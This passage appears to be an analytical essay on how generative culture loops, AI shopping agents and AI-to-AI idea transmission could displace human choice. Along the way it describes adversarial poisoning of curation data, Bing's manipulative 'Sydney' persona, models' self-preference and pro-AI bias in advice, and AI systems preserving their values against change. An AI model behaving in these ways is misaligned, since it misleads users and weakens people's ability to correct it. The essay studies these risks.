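How much this matters depends on where the 40% comes from. If everybody slightly prefers A, nobody loses much. If 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B, B's fans lose the only music they wanted. When people choose between two songs at a time, the output changes in the same way in both cases.

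Offering more songs separates the two cases. If everybody slightly prefers A, more options make B disappear faster. But if B has its own fans, they can usually find a B song in a longer list. With three options, B settles at 20% of the output, and with four, at about 32%. In general, when fans of a rare style always pick it if they see it, it survives only if

fans' share of the picks × number of options > 1

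With four options, as on Midjourney, a style needs the support of more than a quarter of the people choosing. A style that 5% of people love would need more than 20 options.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, proved a similar result for less loyal fans who choose from very many options. If each group picked its own style ten times as readily as the other group's, their formula puts the final share of a 40% taste between 33% and 44%. But in their simulations, the generator drifted to a compromise when the two tastes were too close together. Both groups might like the compromise well enough, or it might be something neither wanted.

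They also tested two opposed tastes on the same ten classes of pictures. Their measure of variety is 0 if all the pictures belong to one class and 2.3 if the classes are equally common. It ended at 1.10 when each taste accounted for half of the picks, 0.79 with a 60–40 split, and only 0.04 with a 70–30 split, which is about the same as with a single taste. A large minority can therefore preserve some variety, but a minority of 30% preserved almost none in this test.

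Falahati and colleagues show that when a large number of options does protect both tastes, the split between them matches a standard formula for a fair bargain between parties of unequal weight. But the weights depend on how many picks each person makes, so someone who picks a hundred songs a day counts a hundred times as much as someone who picks one.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, reach a less hopeful conclusion because they model disagreement as random noise around a score that everyone shares. The noise is independent for each option, as if people's moods varied but no group had lasting tastes of its own. In their model, the output ends up reflecting only the average taste. Real audiences probably have both varying moods and groups with lasting differences in taste, so the two papers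 may each describe part of what would happen.

Zhao and colleagues also show that a loop that trains on picks alone is unstable, because a tiny change in taste can switch the entire output from one style to another. Style A would eventually take over if it won 50.1% of pairings with style B, but B would take over if A won only 49.9%. But a style that wins 50.1% of pairings needs about 2,300 rounds to get from half of the output to 99% of it, while one that wins 60% needs about 22. No company is likely to retrain a generator thousands of times on nothing but picks, so strong preferences are the main concern.

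### When some of the picks aren't sincere

A rival company, a political group or a fraudster could pay people to pick badly. In the example with styles A and B, suppose some pickers always choose B to spoil the generator, and the rest choose A 60% of the time. If more than one picker in six is a saboteur, B is chosen more often than A, and the loop shifts the output towards B, the style that genuine listeners like less.

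Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, show that the output still moves towards what genuine users want if the saboteurs' picks are positively correlated with those users' picks, but that this is not guaranteed if the correlation is negative.

In their experiment, users had a fixed order of preference among ten classes of pictures, and an attacker reversed 20% of the recorded preferences. When the attacker chose carefully which to reverse, the generator ended up making mostly the pictures users liked least. Reversing the same number at random did much less damage, although the results varied from run to run. The attacker knew how many of the reversals would succeed, which a real one might not. But fraud is already common on streaming services, and a company that trained on plays without removing those made by bots would be training on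 the fraudsters' picks too.

Honest picks can also have bad effects when companies train on one another's output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two generators that do this. When a generator trains only on its own output, more human picking always helps. With two generators, people's picks change the first, its output changes the second, and the second's output becomes training data for the first. They found conditions in which this loop makes human picking less effective or even harmful to the users who did it, and their experiments confirmed that more picking doesn't always help. This is a problem for the claim that human choice keeps culture serving people, because everyone in the model picks what they really want.

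### Mixing in human work

Developers can keep a loop from collapsing by mixing in reference data, which comes from outside it and is usually human-made. Suppose half of the reference songs are in style A and half in style B. With two options at a time, and A still winning 60% of pairings, the output settles as follows:

| Reference data in training | A's final share | B's final share |
|---|---|---|
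| None | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 98% | 2% |
| 10% | 79% | 21% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% |

Reference data protects minority tastes by giving everyone's picks less influence. Even 10% reference data in the training mix keeps B from disappearing. But when reference data makes up half of the mix, people's clear preference for A raises A's share by only five percentage points.

The general proofs require a large share of reference data. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if this share is above (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of options, the output stays close to the reference data and still becomes more appealing than it was at the start. With four options, the threshold is 75%. Zhao and colleagues proved that above the same threshold the output always settles at a single stable mix. With two options and 75% reference data, if no option's score changed by more than 0.1, at most 2.5% of the output would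 change, however long the loop ran. For smaller reference shares and a limited number of options, they leave open whether the output settles at all. The table suggests that it often will, at least in simple cases.

Reference data is also a poor defence against saboteurs. When Wei and Zhang added real pictures to the sabotaged loop, the output moved towards the mix of classes in those pictures, not towards what users preferred. If the reference songs were 90% folk, they would pull the output towards folk whether or not anybody wanted it.

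Developers may also find it hard to get data from outside the loop. LAION-5B, a huge collection of web pictures, already contained AI-made ones, and by 2025 most new e-books on Amazon had some AI text. A company could use only older work, but that would keep pulling its songs towards past tastes.

### Does whoever makes the culture decide what people want?

All of these results assume that people's tastes stay the same while the generator changes. Jan Kulveit's main reply to Tom Davidson was that tastes will change too. Davidson had argued that people could keep culture serving them as long as they had most of the money. Kulveit answered that culture largely sets consumers' preferences, which economists usually take as given. If AI systems made nearly all culture, they would therefore also set what people want to buy.

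He gave an example of influence that doesn't come from wealth. He wrote that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan often influence right-wing discussion among Americans on Twitter, and that the people behind them may live mainly on what they earn from their posts. He thinks they influence even Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer.

Davidson found the point interesting but replied that people will own or control the AI systems that make culture, so they will still control this influence on their preferences. He also suggested that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced Musk's power, as Davidson's account of cultural evolution would predict. Another commenter, answering on Kulveit's behalf, asked why people already produce clickbait. The commenter argued that many owners would tell their AI systems to earn money or influence by any means that worked, and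 that the owners might be shareholders in companies competing to make the most clickable posts.

Human ownership of AI systems does address one version of the worry, that the systems will shape taste for their own purposes. But the people who own a music generator are mostly not the people who listen to its songs. Someone whose pension fund holds shares in a music company has no more say over the songs than any other listener. And if every company earns more by making people want what is cheap to generate, new owners won't make much difference.

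Kulveit's point doesn't by itself show that people would be worse off, since culture has always shaped taste. People tend to like the scales and rhythms they grew up with, and nobody thinks this makes their enjoyment false. But the point is a problem for the argument's idea of serving people. If taste follows whatever generators produce, people will get what they pick almost regardless of what that is. To say that culture still serves them, we would need to look at what they would endorse on reflection or what is good for them.

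### When taste follows the output

Xiukun Wei, who led the study of sabotage, has since built changing tastes into the loop. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe each option by its features and give people a taste for each feature. After every round of retraining, taste moves a little towards the new output:

new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × average features of the output

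Here β is the rate of drift. If it is 0, tastes are fixed, and if it is 1, people want exactly the mix they were last given.

Suppose people's taste starts at 0.55 for style A and 0.45 for style B, which makes A win 60% of pairings, as before. At first, only 10% of the generator's songs are in style A. If tastes stay fixed, A overtakes B after 12 rounds, as the sad endings did. If taste moves 0.5% of the way towards the output in each round, A still overtakes B, but after 15 rounds. If taste moves 2% of the way, A's share rises to about 18% and then falls until B takes over completely.

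The listeners had the same preferences at the start in all three cases. If tastes stay fixed, the loop finds what people like best wherever it starts. If tastes drift, people may instead come to like what the generator happened to make first. Much therefore depends on whether the generator adapts to people's tastes faster than its output changes them.

Wei and colleagues prove that if developers train on picks alone, any option can become the end point, where the generator makes nothing else and people want nothing else. An option with a large enough early advantage locks in. But the proof covers only the last stage of an option's takeover. If the options have no features in common, the winner must already make up at least 87.5% of the output, and people's taste must already be close to it.

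Their experiments started earlier, with the same ten classes of pictures at about 10% each, and used software to simulate the users' taste. When the simulated users preferred only planes at first, planes made up more than 95% of the output after 20 rounds. When they preferred cats at first, cats took over in the same way.

These runs don't show that drift causes lock-in, because a fixed taste for planes would also have filled the output with planes. Faster drift actually slowed this process, because the output began as an even mix and diluted users' taste for planes until planes became common. A better test would start with users who slightly prefer planes and a generator that mostly makes cats, then vary the rate of drift.

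Nobody has measured that rate in people. Wei and colleagues set β to 0.01 in their main experiments and cite studies in which AI output influenced users, such as the experiment with opinionated writing assistants. That experiment covered a single writing session, so it doesn't show how far people's taste moves between one version of a generator and the next, or whether it moves back.

People's taste may also move away from whatever is common, which would tend to protect variety. People get tired of songs they hear too often, and Luminate found that listeners were coming to like AI music less. To test which way taste moves, researchers could give two groups of listeners generators that lean in opposite directions for several months, then let everyone choose from the same balanced set of songs without telling them where the songs came from.

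Reference data also helps when tastes drift. When an even mix of real pictures made up 90% of the training data, the output stayed close to even whether users began by preferring planes or cats. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data always leads to one stable outcome, but at this experiment's settings, their proof applies only if picks make up no more than about one part in ten billion of the training data. They observed the stability at 90% but did not prove it. That stability also has a drawback, since output that stays close to the reference data hardly reflects what users want. When reference data made up half of the training data, planes settled at about half of the output.

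A company could also choose its reference data to keep particular subjects in its system's output. Wei and colleagues tested this with users who at first wanted only planes. The goal was for frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each make up at least 8% of the output. They calculated the cheapest reference data that would achieve this, assuming that pictures of these four classes cost 25 to 30 times as much as pictures of planes. The resulting reference data made up a third of the training data and consisted almost entirely of the four classes. All four stayed above 8% for the test's 20 rounds. An even mix of real pictures also achieved this when it made up 80% of the training data, but it cost about 50% more.

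Someone had to decide that frogs and trucks deserved protection and that 8% was enough. That decision couldn't have come from the users' picks, because a loop trained on those picks alone would have almost eliminated all four classes.

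## What if AI systems also do the choosing?

People's choices can train a generator or stop a bad song from spreading only as long as people make them. AI systems have begun to make some of these choices, and the argument about human choice doesn't cover a culture in which AI systems make most of them.

People can hand over some or all of a choice. Suppose the baker wants a new cookbook. A search page might show her 20 books to choose from. An assistant might summarise the reviews of three books for her to choose between. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks for her, could choose the book and buy it. Her own pick halves the pool 4.3 times with the search page, 1.6 times with the assistant, and not at all with the agent.

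The book she ends up with may be no worse. If she asked for dairy-free cakes and metric weights, those conditions could rule out more books than she would ever have compared. The agent could also check 500 reviews to find out whether the cakes worked, then buy the book she would still approve of the next morning rather than the one with the best photograph. The risk is that the agent will follow its own leanings on everything she didn't specify.

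### How much choosing have people handed over?

The best current figures are for shopping, which includes books and games but is mostly for other things. In *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, Wahba (2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

Many people now get suggestions from AI but make the purchase themselves. According to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026), one in five shoppers started with AI in the week of sales after Thanksgiving. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American shopping sites through links from AI services rose by 91% in a year. These visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase. The suggestions may have suited people well, or people who ask an assistant may have already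 decided to buy something.

Far fewer people let an agent complete the purchase. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier, so agents probably accounted for about 0.05%. Their share is growing quickly from almost nothing. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-screening company Forter, puts agents' orders at 197 times the level of the previous peak season.

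People handed over part of the choosing much earlier in entertainment, where they often let a service pick the next song, but they still hear the song and can skip it. If an agent buys a novel as the baker's present for a nephew, neither the baker nor the nephew has chosen it.

### Do AI systems choose what people would choose?

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis, Kulveit and colleagues tested whether language models favour things that a language model has described. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then wrote descriptions of the same things. For each product, the models worked from a bare list of facts that GPT-4 had extracted from the human-written advertisement.

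The same five models then saw the human and AI descriptions of each item side by side and had to recommend one. They saw each pair twice, in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. People also chose between the descriptions, without knowing who had written them. With GPT-4's descriptions, the results were:

| | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
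|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The comparison with people matters because, if AI descriptions were simply better, people should have favoured them as strongly as the models did. But only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call this test preliminary. The gap was also much smaller for films, the only cultural works in the experiment. People favoured GPT-3.5's film descriptions 57% of the time, and models 56%.

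A gap as large as the one for products could matter well before agents do most of the buying. Suppose a shop sells equally good products in pairs, one with a human description and one with an AI description, and that people choose the AI-described product 36% of the time while agents choose it 89% of the time. Once agents make just over a quarter of the purchases, the AI-described products outsell the others, even though most people prefer the human descriptions. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) forecasts that AI-driven sales, a looser category than agents' purchases, will grow from roughly 3% of American online sales this year to 15% by 2030.

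A distributor can have AI rewrite a film's description without changing the film. Models would affect culture more if they judged the works themselves, as they would if a magazine used AI to screen submissions.

Choosing another company's agent may not help. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data to test whether each model favoured its own writing. On average, models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general leanings would predict, which could easily be chance. But each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the result, but anyone can repeat the calculation with the public data.

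In a typical run, the order of the descriptions alone decided the choice on about 40% of the items, so whoever arranges the options could influence many of an agent's choices.

Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a hiring study in which models did prefer résumés they had written themselves to those written by people or by other models, even when the content was equally good. The bias ranged from 68% to 88%. The preference may depend on the task, since Żatuchin also cites a 2026 study of 20 models judging answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own and nine did the opposite.

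All the models in the original experiment are now old, and *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) warns that a model's bias can reverse within a year. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested somewhat newer models as shoppers. When an AI system rewrote a product's description, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. This effect is much weaker than the one in the original experiment, but the agents chose among many competing products instead of two. An update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash switched the model's preference from the bottom row of the page to the top and substantially changed which products sold. Human taste rarely changes that abruptly, but an update can change an agent's choices for all its users on the same day.

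Labels can shift choices towards human writing. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, asked 556 people and 13 models to judge literary passages by Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of them. They sometimes swapped the authorship labels (Princeton CDH, 2025). Both people and models judged the same text more favourably when it was labelled as human-written. Honest labels might therefore protect human work even when AI systems that favour AI prose do the choosing.

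Training can also reverse a model's preference between human and AI text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) examined models that find passages for a search engine. On a scale where a positive score means the model favours human text, one model scored +96.4 after training on human-written passages and −49.7 after training on AI-written versions of them. Developers could use this to correct a bias, but if they train on unfiltered web text, the growing share written by AI could make search favour AI text even more.

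### What if ideas no longer need people?

An agent that buys a cookbook is still choosing for a person. Kulveit's worry in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* was about ideas that AI systems pass to one another, which would escape the old limit that a ruinous belief dies out with its believers. A simple formula from epidemiology shows why:

new carriers per carrier = number persuaded per year × years as a carrier

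An idea keeps spreading only if each believer persuades more than one other person on average. If believers persuade two people a year and keep the belief for five years, each persuades 10 people. If the belief ruins them after three months, each persuades an average of 0.5 people, and the belief dies out.

Now suppose each AI system carrying the idea passes it to two others. The result is 2, whatever the idea does to people. If a million AI systems carry it and one in a thousand persuades a person each year, it will ruin 1,000 people a year indefinitely, even if none of those people persuades anyone else.

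For this to happen, ideas must both evolve among AI systems and be able to persuade people. One reader of the talk pointed out that an assistant that never communicates with other AI systems could still give its user a terrible idea, but the idea could not evolve to become more persuasive. How much AI systems read of each other's output therefore matters a great deal.

Sahoo offers an early example. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to show a volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney in long conversations. Users and journalists published them, which meant they could become training data, and people later found it easy to get other companies' models to behave similarly. Sahoo thinks the training loop, rather than people, spread the persona. But people coaxed it out, wrote about it and prompted the later models, so its spread still depended on people at most steps.

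### Would such ideas harm people?

One reply was that such ideas would be indifferent to people, not hostile. One reader went further and argued that even human culture has rarely favoured ideas because they benefited people. People in China took toxic immortality elixirs for centuries, while handwashing became widespread only recently, because an idea's harms and benefits often come too late to affect whether it spreads. The reader expected the most successful ideas among AI systems to be the ones those systems copy most readily, and thought these might be too strange to catch on with people.

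The elixir example is a good objection to Kulveit's argument. If the old limit never stopped slow harms, people lose less protection when it disappears than the Xhosa case suggests.

But when people have resources that help ideas spread, copying among AI systems will favor ideas that get people to provide them. Suppose AI systems copy two ideas equally readily, but one also persuades people to pay for more AI systems that spread it. If this makes it grow 1% faster in each round of copying, the ratio of its copies to the other idea's doubles about every 70 rounds, and AI systems can copy much faster than people. Such an idea can win without anyone intending harm. Kulveit expects ideas of this kind, and the indifference reply doesn't rule them out.

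Another reader asked whether the same reasoning applies to social media, where platforms can spread an idea even if its believers are neither sane nor powerful. If it does, the reader thought, the most likely explanation for our survival is that the consequences are bad but not catastrophic. The comparison is reassuring about weakening the old limit but less so about removing it, because social media still relies mostly on people to take up and repeat ideas.

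### Can money and good advisers keep harmful ideas out?

Tom Davidson replied that people with enough money could refuse culture that was bad for them. A reader of Kulveit's talk defended this reply, arguing that people could easily keep harmful AI culture out of their lives unless AI became superhumanly persuasive, which the reader expected to happen late.

Kulveit answered that ordinary persuasion is enough. His example was the philosopher Will MacAskill, who isn't superhumanly persuasive but helped develop ideas that led many people to devote careers and wealth to unselfish goals. Kulveit expects advanced AI to be at least as good at this. The example supports the narrow point that having money doesn't protect people from ideas they find convincing. But it also shows that people can give resources away for reasons they endorse, so giving away wealth doesn't by itself prove that an idea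 has harmed them.

Trustworthy AI advisers would help more, because they could warn people before an idea convinced them. The reader who raised social media estimated perhaps a 10% chance of a catastrophe from such ideas if people have capable advisers that do what they intend. Without such advisers, the reader expected things to go wrong anyway.

The advisers would have to be free of the ideas they were guarding against. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' advice favours AI as an investment, a subject to study and a career. This may sometimes be good advice, but it is a reason to doubt what such a model says about whether people should hand their resources to AI systems.

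The advisers would also have to differ. Suppose each of three advisers misses a harmful idea 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they share blind spots, all three miss it 20% of the time, and the second and third advisers add nothing. The shared taste for GPT-4's prose suggests that mistakes may well overlap. The reply about advisers therefore seems right about what would protect people, but nobody has yet shown that people have that protection.

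Another reply was that AI systems will try to preserve their values and can do so more easily than people, so systems that start out on people's side will stay there. That would slow the drift Kulveit fears, but it would also preserve any mistakes developers had missed.

### Could anyone measure who does the selecting?

Sahoo calls the loss of human control over what spreads "selection displacement" and proposes an index to track it. The index separately scores the share of attention that goes to human-made work, the share of selection that people do, the share of social time people spend with each other instead of AI, and diversity. A sharp fall in any score within a year would trigger an official review.

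Keeping the scores for production and selection separate makes sense because an average would hide differences between them. A music service that played only human-made songs but let AI choose every one would score 100% for production and close to zero for selection.

The selection score is

human share of selection = Σ(reach × share of decisions with human oversight) ÷ Σ reach

Each sum covers all the channels through which culture reaches people. If a bookshop chain reaches 10 million people and its staff oversee 90% of its choices, and a video app reaches 90 million people with oversight of 1% of its choices, the score is 9.9%. A choice has oversight only if somebody can override the algorithm and there are records of people doing so often enough.

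The number of overrides is a poor test. An excellent recommender might fail because it needed few corrections, while a bad one that needed constant correction would pass. Staff could also reach the threshold by making pointless changes.

The score also depends on what counts as selecting. The app narrows 100 million videos to 20 before the viewer picks one. If only decisions by the app's staff count, the human share is close to zero. If we count halvings, the viewer does about 16% of the selecting. If only the final pick counts, she does all of it. Shopping figures have the same problem. Salesforce's *AI and Agents Propel Cyber Week to Record $336.6B in Global Spend* (2025) reports that AI influenced 20% of purchases, but that figure includes personalised recommendations. Agents accounted for only about 0.05% of Stripe's payments.

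Even if researchers agreed on a definition, they would have trouble getting the data. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that shops can't link agents' visits to purchases. Agents are also becoming harder to distinguish from people. According to Forter, 15% of agents' orders went through a shop's ordinary pages, as a person's would, in early September, and 80% did in late November. Streaming services already have a similar problem with fraudsters' bots.

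An experiment would be more informative than a count. For a random sample of purchases, a company could show people the agent's shortlist in random order, without revealing what the agent chose, and ask them to pick. If most people picked what the agent would have bought, handing over the choice changed little. If the agent's picks mostly differed from theirs in the same way, for example by favouring books with AI-written descriptions, the agent was pushing culture in that direction. The list should also include a few books the agent had rejected, since it may have dropped the one a person wanted.

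This wouldn't work for ideas that AI systems pass only to each other, because there is no human choice to compare. Developers could still record how much of what their agents read came from other agents, and how much of it a person saw.
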